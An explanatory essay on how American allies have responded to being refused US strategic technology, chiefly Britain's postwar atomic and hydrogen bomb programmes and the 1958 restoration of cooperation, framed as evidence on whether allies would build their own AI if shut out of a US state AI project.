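# How American allies respond when they are refused American strategic technology

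## What it means for an ally to be refused a technology

Since 1945 the United States has shared a great deal of military and space technology with its allies but has withheld some of it. Britain sent scientists to the wartime project that made the first atomic bombs, then lost access to American nuclear weapons information in 1946. France, Japan, South Korea and Turkey later met refusals over computers, satellite launches and fighter aircraft. Allies that were refused have variously built the technology themselves, bought elsewhere or gone without. This record is relevant to whether allies would build their own artificial intelligence if the United States held the most capable AI in a state project and kept them out.

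A refusal here means any American act that keeps a technology from an ally, including an offer on terms the ally will not accept. A rival programme is an ally's attempt, alone or with others, to produce the same capability without American permission.

### The proposed state AI project

A state AI project would be a government-led programme that concentrates a country's development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, under state control. The United States has no such project. The most official proposal for one is the first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as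 good as humans across all cognitive domains. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

The commission's proposal was milder than its name suggests. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in the American system for ranking government orders. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the design to the executive branch. The recommendation does not mention a role for allies.

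Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared three ways of building advanced AI: private companies, a single government, or the project he favours, an American-led partnership with allies and companies. His ranking, which is based on judgement rather than measurement, puts the single-government project first for security, because a state can impose strict vetting and secrecy, but last for peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse. The same vetting and secrecy would shut allies out. Belfield also thought a fully state-run project "very unlikely". Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would meet fierce legal and political opposition, and the American government has rarely attempted anything similar in recent decades.

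Two years later, that forecast has mostly held, though with some strain. In early 2026 the Defense Department threatened the AI company Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president require businesses to accept government contracts. According to the discussion site SoylentNews, a Fortune editor speculated that this would have amounted to a soft nationalisation. The site also reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought AGI might be better as a government project but did not think this very likely on the current path. In October the journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs cannot be trusted with such a dangerous technology. Ackerman is worried about power inside the United States, whereas the commission was worried about losing a race to China, and a government project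 started for his reason might treat allies differently from one started for the commission's.

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported in October that President Trump had put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. When the Justice Department set up a related task force in November, the attorney general said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). By December the Super Intelligence Force was meeting the companies about a voluntary accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the accord calls for them to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

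The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found their AI agenda still unclear. The priorities listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) are regulatory, covering areas such as data centres, model safety and workers' welfare, and do not include a federal laboratory for building AGI.

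The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, has been compared to the Manhattan Project. It joins national laboratories, companies and universities in an AI platform for scientific research. Japan is a partner and is to pay half of a $1 billion budget, according to a UPI report relayed in CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. This is weak evidence about a state AI project, because Genesis is a science programme and doesn't give the government control of the frontier models.

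Several writers think the nuclear comparison is misleading. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("Artificial intelligence is not the new Manhattan Project"), points out that the bomb came from state-funded, state-directed science, while AI came from Silicon Valley after research budgets had moved into private hands. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) still use the label in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The difference matters for allies because the wartime bomb had no foreign customers, while American AI companies have many. A government that cuts off allies today therefore also reduces its own firms' revenue.

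The American government can also refuse allies a technology that did not come from a state project. Private companies own every frontier AI model in the United States, but in June 2026 two of the most capable became unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the American government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026).

### How and why Washington refuses

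Refusals differ in who can undo them. Some are laws that bind even the president, such as the McMahon Act (the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946), which barred sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Only Congress could loosen it. Others are decisions by officials to withhold a licence under export controls, which require permission to send a technology abroad or to let foreign nationals use it. A department can turn down one request and grant the next. In the 1960s Washington used such controls to keep large American computers from France's nuclear weapons programme.

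Cancelling a promised supply does a different kind of harm, because the ally has already planned around it. Britain was counting on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile, when the Kennedy administration cancelled it in 1962. Restrictive terms are harder to classify. Washington was willing to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German communications satellite, provided that its owners did not use it to compete commercially. American and French officials could reasonably disagree about whether that offer was help or a refusal.

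Counting an ally that only fears a future cut-off stretches the definition of refusal, since Washington has not yet withheld anything. European governments had free use of GPS, the American military's navigation system, but they paid for their own satellites, Galileo, partly because they might lose GPS in a crisis. Such cases should still be included, because a government that waits for the cut-off before it starts building will spend years without the technology. They should carry less weight than an actual refusal such as the McMahon Act, because a government can easily claim fear after the fact, especially if it wanted the contracts anyway.

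Four reasons recur when the United States refuses an ally a technology. The oldest is secrecy, because sharing a secret with an ally gives adversaries another place to steal it from. Belfield notes that this worry is associated with Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed atomic secrets to Moscow from inside the Manhattan Project. The British authorities caught him in 1950, four years after the McMahon Act, so his case can explain why the ban lasted but not why it was imposed. Washington has also wanted to limit the number of states with nuclear weapons, even among its allies. It has protected American firms from competitors, as the Symphonie terms suggest. And it has used supply to control how allies act, most bluntly when it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air-defence system. For AI, Belfield adds a reason that combines several of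 these. A joint project might end in gridlock or in allies outvoting the United States, and Washington may simply not want to share the benefits.

The reason for a refusal affects whether it will last. A refusal meant to stop the spread of a weapon loses much of its purpose once the ally has the weapon. One meant to protect an American industry may become firmer when the ally becomes a competitor. One meant to protect secrets may ease as the ally improves its security, but the ally cannot prove that it has no spies.

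Another possibility is that nobody in Washington was thinking about allies. According to Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, officials ordering the June shutdown were worried about domestic cybersecurity, export controls were the strongest tool they had, and no one seriously considered what would happen abroad. If he is right, the usual list of motives is incomplete, and an ally can be refused a technology even if it has given Washington no reason to refuse it.

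### What an ally can do about it

An allied government can build the technology alone, as France did with its nuclear weapons. It can build with others, as European countries did with Galileo and the Ariane rocket. It can bargain for readmission, the restoration of American cooperation, as Britain did until 1958. It can buy from another supplier, as Turkey did when it turned to Russia after failing to agree terms for American air defences. Or it can accept dependence, which attracts the least attention and may well be the most common choice. Canada took part in the wartime bomb project, fell under the same ban as Britain in 1946, and built reactors but no bomb.

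These courses overlap considerably. Britain built first and bargained throughout, and an ally can use a rival programme as leverage in a negotiation even if nobody expects to finish it. Dependence also varies in degree. Belfield describes three tiers of partner countries in the F-35 programme, which reflect how much they paid, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. An ally in the top tier still depends on the United States, but it has more bargaining power than a customer that joins later.

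Leicht himself prefers that allies bargain for AI by building leverage, signing access deals and making American firms need them. He grants that this fails if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and Washington cannot be relied on. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model, almost regardless of what that requires. Writers on this subject disagree mostly about those two premises, and past refusals can provide evidence only about Washington's reliability.

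### How to judge a case

A rival programme that follows a refusal need not result from it, so the first step in studying any past refusal is to establish cause. Governments also want bombs, rockets and fighters for prestige, for jobs or because a neighbour threatens them. Dates are the most useful evidence. An ally that had a design team and a budget before the refusal would probably have built anyway. The refusal was the cause if the ally had an order ready to sign with an American supplier and dropped it the month after. In many cases the fairest verdict will be that the refusal changed the timing or scale of something the ally already half intended.

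How long an ally took to build a refused technology depends on which dates are used. The count can start at the refusal or at the decision to build, which can be years apart, so a claim that an ally "took six years" means little unless it specifies the start. It should also specify the end point, because a successful first test doesn't mean the ally has a working force.

Costs are easier to compare across decades and currencies as shares of GDP than as sums of money. Hendrycks et al. put the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP, a rough yardstick for what a determined state will spend. Any assessment of the ally's losses also has to include what it gave up to fund the effort and any American goodwill it lost.

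Accounts of an ally becoming independent most often fail the test of how much dependence remained. France is the standard example of an ally that went its own way, yet Belfield mentions that its aircraft carrier, the *Charles de Gaulle*, launches its planes with a steam catapult that Americans designed and built. Britain's nuclear submarines carry American missiles. Since an ally can stop depending on the United States for one component and still depend on it for another, it is useful to ask what Washington could still stop, and how quickly.

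Finally, did Washington relent, and if so, was it because of the ally's rival programme? Washington can resume cooperation because the ally has shown it will manage without American technology, because a common enemy has become more frightening, or because a new president takes a different view. Only the first reason would support the claim that building a rival programme works as a bargaining move.

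Even careful answers to these questions can mislead, because the famous cases are the ones in which an ally built the technology itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington refused its allies twenty times and that four rival programmes followed. A historian who studies only those four may conclude that refusals produce rivals, when only one in five did. The other cases are easy to miss because a ministry that looked at its budget and dropped the matter leaves only a file that few people open, while rocket and bomb programmes are recorded in museums and memoirs.

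There may also be a bias in the other direction. If American officials tend to offer better terms to allies they think could build the technology themselves, then the allies they refuse are disproportionately weak, and the low rate of building among them understates how likely a strong ally would be to build it. Nobody has the full list of refusals needed to work out how far the two biases offset each other.

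## Britain builds its own atomic bomb, 1946–1952

Britain was the first country to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum showing that a moderate amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, would make an extremely efficient explosive. The Maud Committee, a group of senior scientists, turned the memorandum into a plan in July 1941, and Winston Churchill and the chiefs of staff had accepted the plan by September.

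Brown describes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* how Britain then lost its lead. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British showed no enthusiasm because they thought they were ahead in the science. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned him that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that, however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". A year later Britain could not spare the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot plant. The American effort had meanwhile grown into the Manhattan Project, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in.

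Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in August 1943 to work on the bomb together. The preamble of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) says that the two countries would work faster if they pooled their scientists and resources, and would waste them by building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain sent its scientists to North America and built no plants of its own. Each government promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.

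The terms on information were less generous than British ministers later implied. Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, quotes them in full in his summary, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Scientists working on the same part of the research would exchange all their information, but exchange on the design, construction and operation of large plants depended on ad hoc arrangements that a joint body, the Combined Policy Committee, had to approve. British physicists could therefore learn how the bomb worked, but no one was obliged to show British engineers how to run a plutonium factory. Churchill also left it to the president to decide what share of any post-war commercial benefits would be fair for Britain.

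The promise about peacetime came a year later, when Roosevelt and Churchill talked at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. A memorandum of the conversation recorded their agreement that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told no one in his government about the agreement. After he died, American officials could not find their copy of the memorandum and were puzzled when the British mentioned it.

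### The refusal and the McMahon Act

The Truman administration began to refuse Britain help with atomic energy before Congress did. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. The Combined Policy Committee was supposed to turn this into a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, but according to Arneson it ran into two problems. The first was that the United Nations Charter requires members to register their international agreements, so a new deal on atomic weapons would have become public just as the UN was starting to discuss international control. The second was that Britain announced it would build large reactors to make plutonium, for research and for eventual industrial or military use, and the American members doubted that they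 should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

The committee reached complete deadlock on 15 April 1946. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, his own account, printed in a newspaper in 1956 and preserved by Papers Past, Truman recalled the British demanding that the Americans either make bombs available until UN control took effect or supply the data Britain needed to start its own production. Attlee argued in a series of telegrams that Britain had given up its own plants during the war and was entitled to the results. He also complained that the Americans cooperated much more readily over uranium ore, where they gained, than on matters that benefited Britain. Truman replied that nobody had told him the November memorandum covered help with building a plutonium reactor, and that he would not have signed it on that understanding. He took its wording on cooperation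 to mean basic science only.

Attlee got little help from Canada. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946) reports that Attlee asked Mackenzie King to take a strong line on the meaning of the phrase, and that King declined.

Congress then wrote the refusal into law. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 was mainly meant to move atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission, and it would have allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked at the wartime laboratory in Montreal. Senators who wanted to guard the atomic "secret" could now point to a British spy, and they rewrote the section called "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". The Senate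 passed the bill on a voice vote, the House passed it by 265 to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

The McMahon Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs) and the use of that material to generate power. The maximum penalty for passing on such data was death. The Act also banned exports of fissile material. The statement of purpose in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) mentions sharing industrial information "on a reciprocal basis", but sharing had to wait until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. UN talks on such safeguards failed, so Congress never made that declaration.

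The wartime promises could not prevent any of this. Roosevelt had made the Quebec Agreement without asking the Senate to approve it, and under American law a later statute overrides that kind of agreement. Most members of Congress did not know about it. McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if they had seen the agreement, though he may have said this to please Churchill. When members of the congressional atomic energy committee learned of the agreement in 1947, it embarrassed the administration because it seemed to give Britain a veto over American use of the bomb.

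### The British decisions, 1945–1947

By the time Truman signed the Act, the British government had been preparing for a year. Attlee set up GEN 75, a small committee of ministers on atomic matters, in August 1945. By September, Brown writes, officials had contingency plans for making plutonium. In October Attlee announced a research establishment, soon sited at Harwell, and in December ministers approved a reactor (then called a pile) to produce plutonium. Lord Portal, who ran the production side of the project, told the Commonwealth prime ministers at their meeting in spring 1946 what progress he had made at Harwell, according to the *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers* in the archive of DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry.

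None of these steps formally committed Britain to a weapon, although few of the people involved expected anything else. Churchill told Parliament in November 1945 that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and no one challenged him, according to *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog. The Air Staff issued a formal requirement for an atomic bomb on 9 August 1946. Truman had signed the Act only eight days earlier, which left very little time to conceive and write the requirement in response.

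Accounts differ on the date of the best-known moment in the story. Michael Perrin, Portal's deputy, told the BBC in 1982 that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had insisted on a British bomb "whatever it costs", with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Perrin said Bevin had recently had an unpleasant conversation with James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, and did not want any later foreign secretary to be spoken to like that. Brown places the remark in January 1947. The more usual date is 25 October 1946, when GEN 75 discussed a plant to enrich uranium and Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, the two main economic ministers, objected to the expense. October fits the phrase "whatever it costs" better, since neither minister was at the January meeting to object.

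Attlee was calmer but just as firm. He wrote to Bevin in November 1946 that the Americans should not think Britain could not get on without them, "for we can". On 8 January 1947 he convened a committee, GEN 163, which met only once and approved research and development on atomic weapons under special secrecy. Bevin told the meeting that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". The ministers knew the country's finances were desperate, and *What’s the Context?* says it was no coincidence that Attlee left out the spending ministers.

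Parliament did not learn that Britain was developing atomic weapons until May 1948, in a short answer to a question. Historians disagree about how much Parliament mattered before then. Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence*, the official history commissioned by the UK Atomic Energy Authority, gives it almost no role. Roitto's *Dissenting Visions* (2015) gives it a larger one, and also puts more weight on the officials who set the course in 1945 and 1946. In Roitto's account, each early choice made the next one harder to avoid, and ministers in January 1947 were largely approving what their civil servants had already begun.

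### High Explosive Research

The weapons project was called High Explosive Research, a deliberately dull name. Its leader was William Penney, a mathematician who had studied blast effects at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. John Cockcroft ran the research at Harwell, and Christopher Hinton, an engineer from the chemical industry, built the factories.

Penney's side of the work started with a large advantage because about two dozen scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, on most parts of the bomb. They came home understanding the implosion design, in which a shell of high explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, who became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. According to *What's the Context?*, American officials knew how capable these men were and considered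 Britain the country most likely to build the next bomb.

Penney's team knew the bomb's design but still had to manufacture the explosive charges to very fine tolerances, along with the firing circuits and the small neutron source that starts the reaction. Hinton had less information, because the Americans had kept the British away from Hanford, the site in Washington State where they made their plutonium. The Hanford reactors used river water for cooling, and a reactor of that type could run out of control if the water supply failed. Britain had few places remote enough for one, so Hinton's engineers cooled their two piles at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, by blowing air through them. British chemists working in Canada devised their own process for separating plutonium from spent uranium. The first Windscale pile started up in October 1950, and the plant produced its first plutonium metal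 early in 1952.

This division between what Britain knew and what it had to rediscover closely matches the terms of the Quebec Agreement. British scientists had received the most information in areas where the agreement promised full exchange and the least about large plants. They therefore knew least about making fissile material, which is the hardest part of building a bomb.

### Two attempts at repair

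Britain kept asking for American help while it built its bomb, and for a time it held uranium ore that the United States needed. The two governments had split new ore equally since July 1946. Britain had no working reactors to use its share, so ore piled up there while the American bomb programme ran short. By late 1947, when the Truman administration reopened talks, the British stockpile had reached about 3,200 tons.

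The result was the modus vivendi of January 1948, an informal arrangement that the three governments recorded in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee so that it would not need Senate approval. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the congressional committee on atomic energy how much the Americans had gained. The British cabinet had instructed its negotiators not to ship a single pound of the stockpile, but they gave up most of it. The United States would also receive everything the mines of the Belgian Congo produced for the next two years, and Britain gave up its right to be consulted before Washington used the bomb.

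In return Britain got technical exchange in nine agreed areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Lovett assured Congress that "we stand to learn more than we give". He had reason to exaggerate to a suspicious Congress, but Arneson's later summary supports him. American officials shared less than the British had hoped, which Arneson attributes to the McMahon Act. Britain had traded ore, which it could deliver at once, for information that American officials could not legally supply in full. The Pentagon's doubts about sharing grew when Donald Maclean, a diplomat at the British embassy who was secretly a Soviet spy, confirmed that Britain was going to make weapons.

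In a second attempt that went further than the first, State Department officials urged new talks in May 1949, partly because the ore arrangement was about to expire. *Memorandum for the Secretary. A Program for Tripartite Negotiations* (2023) summarises their paper. Congress was hostile. According to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949), Senator Bourke Hickenlooper found any plan to give away American secrets "offensive" and thought the proposals illegal. Senator Eugene Millikin said that the United States had all the advantages and could easily get what it wanted from the British.

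Millikin was wrong about the British. The State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) record that when the three governments met in September, the British members said their country had the resources and information to carry out its programme, including making and testing bombs. During the talks, Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly and weakened the case for keeping secrets from Britain.

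On 2 December Carroll Wilson, the general manager of the American atomic energy commission, described how a partnership might work, and Arneson (1949) sent his remarks to the British side in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson)*. Wilson thought full exchange on weapons was now necessary. But he wanted leading British scientists to join the American programme, where their ideas could improve a large existing stockpile, and he admitted that this would curtail Britain's own weapons work for the next few years. Ten days later newspapers reported, citing "diplomatic quarters", that Britain and Canada were willing to give up making bombs in return for research secrets (Papers Past's *Partnership In Atomic Weapons*). The newspapers' sources were anonymous, so the story is weak evidence of what Attlee would have signed, and Arneson stressed in his letter that Wilson's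 ideas were not formal proposals.

On 2 February 1950, the British police arrested Fuchs, who had confessed to spying for Moscow. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wrote that the talks returned to their starting point and went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. Brown thinks a joint programme was already unlikely, and the July 1949 committee meeting supports his view. But the executive branch had been discussing a degree of exchange that it had ruled out in 1946, and no official could have defended that before Congress after the arrest. Two more scandals followed when Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist who had worked at Harwell, disappeared to the Soviet Union in October 1950 and Maclean defected in 1951.

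In October 1951, Congress loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235*, which let the government share certain restricted data with other nations if the president made a formal determination and informed the congressional committee. Weapons design remained off limits.

### The test and the first bombs

Churchill returned to office that same month, unsure whether Britain needed to make its own bombs. He said the country "should have the art rather than the article", meaning the ability to make bombs without necessarily making them, but Cherwell talked him out of this position. In January 1952 Churchill went to Washington, confident that he could shame the Truman administration into sharing what British scientists had helped create, but came home with nothing tangible.

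British officials wanted to test their bomb at the American range in the Pacific, but the Americans turned them down in 1950 and later offered their Nevada site on terms that London disliked. Britain chose Australia instead. On 3 October 1952 Penney's team exploded a plutonium device inside the hull of an old frigate off the Monte Bello Islands.

Britain tested its first bomb six years and two months after the McMahon Act was signed, five years and nine months after the GEN 163 decision, and nearly seven years after the first pile was approved in December 1945. It still had no usable force. The Royal Air Force received its first bomb in November 1953 and the jet bombers to carry it in 1955. The stockpile was about ten bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. The United States already had a formidable stockpile when Britain tested, and a month later it exploded a thermonuclear device far more powerful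 than anything Britain had.

The cost is usually put at about £100 million by late 1951, which Attlee's government had hidden from Parliament. That is somewhat under 0.2% of Britain's GDP over the five years from 1947, less than half the share that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. Britain's share was lower partly because it did not have to pay again for the research at Los Alamos. The money spent also understates the burden on a country that was short of steel, engineers and building labour and was trying to rebuild its industry and cities.

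### Would Britain have built without the ban?

The dates suggest that Britain would have built its own bomb even without the American refusal. The plutonium plans, Harwell and the first pile all came before the McMahon Act, and Cherwell was reluctant to depend on America before there was anything to refuse. Britain's plans may even have partly caused the refusal, since American officials gave its announcement that it would make plutonium as one of their reasons for holding back in early 1946.

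Gowing's explanation of the 1947 decision barely depends on the McMahon Act. *What's the Context?* quotes her judgement that if Britain wanted to be sure of the protection of an atomic deterrent, it had to make one itself. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Britain at the time, and would have had none even if Congress had not restricted the exchange of information. She also thought that the decision owed less to any immediate threat than to a general feeling that a great power must have such a weapon. This second reason fits later events better, because Britain carried on building after the North Atlantic Treaty gave it an American commitment in April 1949, although it had by then spent a good deal on the plants.

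Britain apparently turned down an offer of American atomic bombs in 1949. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison, 1992) reports on a record of a British Chiefs of Staff meeting that February, which describes a proposal by General Eisenhower that Britain abandon its atomic programme in return for a number of American bombs. John Kent, the historian who found the document, concluded that the British were determined to build their own bomb with or without American approval. Another historian, John Simpson, doubted that Eisenhower could have delivered on the offer, because the law forbade American officials even to discuss such a deal. Britain therefore had reason to distrust the offer, and its refusal does not show that it would have declined a reliable one.

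Other evidence suggests that Britain might have accepted less than a full programme of its own. In April 1946 its negotiators had asked for bombs or data, and in 1951 Churchill was briefly content with knowing how to make bombs without having them. If the United States had been willing, with the approval of Congress, to hand over bombs to British control, it might have persuaded London to build fewer of its own or to build them later. The McMahon Act ruled out such an offer, so this was never tested. The Act also meant that Hinton's engineers spent years designing the kinds of reactors and chemical plants that the Americans had been running since 1944. Hinton did not entirely mind, because he thought the Act would make the British think for themselves.

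## Britain regains American cooperation, 1954–1963

British ministers had hoped their 1952 test would restore American cooperation. It did not, partly because the American thermonuclear test a month later left Britain several years behind again. A thermonuclear or hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, which releases far more energy. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled changes to the law, saw little for the United States to gain from sharing.

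Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, called the McMahon Act a "terrible piece of legislation" and said he was personally ashamed of it. That December he and Churchill met in Bermuda and discussed giving the RAF American bombs in wartime, but the RAF could not adapt its aircraft to carry them without knowing their size and weight. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed more exchange of such details, but it still barred officials from revealing important information about the design or manufacture of a weapon's nuclear parts, which was what Britain most wanted.

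In June 1956 the Eisenhower administration agreed to give Britain technology for nuclear-powered submarines, relying on the attorney general's broad reading of the 1954 Act. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1956) voted unanimously to tell Eisenhower that this reading "seriously disturbed" its members. Eisenhower, who was facing an election, withdrew the offer.

### The British hydrogen bomb

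At the Bermuda meeting Churchill had told Eisenhower that Britain did not intend to build a hydrogen bomb, because the RAF thought atomic bombs were enough for most targets. Three months later the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb with a yield equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, about 600 times that of Penney's device. The British chiefs of staff then recommended that Britain build a hydrogen bomb. A committee of senior ministers agreed in June 1954, and the full cabinet followed on 27 July, after some members complained that Churchill had not consulted them.

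The head of the navy, Admiral McGrigor, argued that Britain needed the hydrogen bomb to claim membership of "the Allied H-Club". Ministers also hoped it would restore the nuclear relationship with the United States and give Britain some influence over American defence policy. They had reason to hurry, because Washington was considering a moratorium on nuclear tests that would have left Britain permanently behind. The 1954 decision is therefore better evidence than the 1947 one that an ally refused a technology may build it partly to regain American cooperation.

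Cherwell told Churchill, "We think we know how to make an H-bomb." Penney was less confident. Two British scientists had attended an American conference on the subject in April 1946, but the design discussed there turned out not to work, and the McMahon Act had cut Britain off from later American research. Penney's team worked out the principle over the next two years, helped by studying debris from a Soviet test. By April 1956 they had settled on two stages, nicknamed Tom and Dick. Radiation from Tom, a fission bomb, would squeeze Dick, a separate sphere of uranium and fusion fuel, until the fuel ignited.

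Australia would not allow hydrogen bomb tests on its territory and New Zealand refused the use of its Kermadec Islands, so Britain set up its test base on Christmas Island in the Pacific. The United States also claimed the island but let the British use it.

The first three tests of Operation Grapple, in May and June 1957, were disappointing. Two attempts at a two-stage bomb yielded about 300 and 200 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), well short of a megaton. The largest explosion, at about 720 kilotons, came from Orange Herald, essentially a very big fission bomb, but the government was content to let newspapers report that Britain now had the hydrogen bomb. Grapple X, which used a simpler second stage, succeeded on 8 November 1957 with a yield of 1.8 megatons, three years and three months after the cabinet's decision. Grapple Y reached about 3 megatons in April 1958, and the four Grapple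 Z tests that August and September ranged from 24 kilotons to about 1 megaton.

### Sputnik and Macmillan's visit

Harold Macmillan became prime minister in January 1957, soon after American pressure had forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt in the Suez crisis. He had known Eisenhower since the war and began repairing relations. He got his opportunity on 4 October, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans had assumed that their technology kept them safe, and they now saw that the Soviet Union was ahead in at least one field.

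According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the American atomic energy commission, visited Macmillan on 9 October. The next day Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower and to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state. Eisenhower replied in *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan* that he had "long been an earnest advocate of closer ties". In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan agreed that they should meet, and presented cooperation as a way to organise the whole free world against communism rather than as a favour to Britain.

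The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that on 22 October, before Macmillan arrived, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed to announce that they would ask Congress to change the law. Dulles was wary of the British, who wanted to stress their special relationship with Washington. He thought American alliances were in a "somewhat precarious state" because the allies relied increasingly on nuclear weapons but had little part in decisions about them, and he preferred steps that Washington could later extend to all the allies.

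A fire in one of the Windscale piles on 10 October might have made British engineers look incompetent. Macmillan worried that the news would spoil the talks, and he ordered spare copies of the accident report destroyed. The talks still went well. In the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (The American Presidency Project, 1957), the two leaders called national self-sufficiency "out of date", and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for an amendment. They set up two study groups, one on missiles and one on nuclear cooperation. Strauss, who had opposed sharing in 1949, led the nuclear group with his British counterpart, Edwin Plowden, who helped change his mind.

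The New York Times expected a stiff battle in Congress. In a report preserved by Papers Past, it wrote that the administration had decided to fight for the change with "the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik".

### The "substantial progress" clause

Strauss sent the administration's draft to the Joint Committee in January 1958. Eisenhower wanted freedom to cooperate with all of NATO, but at the hearings that month members asked his officials pointed questions about the spread of nuclear weapons. The members also disliked a proposed exchange in which the United States would pay $30 a gram for plutonium that cost Britain $12 to make.

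Congress narrowed the bill, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 July. Its provision on weapons information, still in force and published in GovInfo's *Access to Restricted Data*, sets two special conditions. The information must be necessary to improve the other country's ability to design, develop or make atomic weapons, and that country must already have "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The president must also decide that sharing will help American defence without unreasonable risk, and the country must be contributing materially to mutual defence. A related section, also published by GovInfo, applies the "substantial progress" condition to nuclear material for weapons.

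The Joint Committee explained in its report on the bill that, to qualify, an ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons and have its own laboratories, factories, testing station and trained staff. One or two successful tests would not be enough. Only Britain qualified, and Canada was excluded because it had no bomb of its own.

Members of Congress worried about proliferation and did not want to help a new country build its first bomb, so the clause limited help to countries that had already built one. But this gave an ally that wanted American designs a reason to develop its own bomb first, at great expense and with no guarantee that Washington would accept the result as sufficient.

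The administration had wanted more latitude. Dulles told Macmillan that the amendments were "satisfactory though not quite what we had wanted", according to Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of their talks. Within a year, the United States also made more restricted agreements with Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to a history in the nuclear archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

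### What the two countries exchanged

Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendment became law, and it came into force on 4 August. Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*, recalled the two countries' fruitful scientific collaboration during the war. The signing came almost twelve years after the McMahon Act shut Britain out, and five years and nine months after Britain's first nuclear test.

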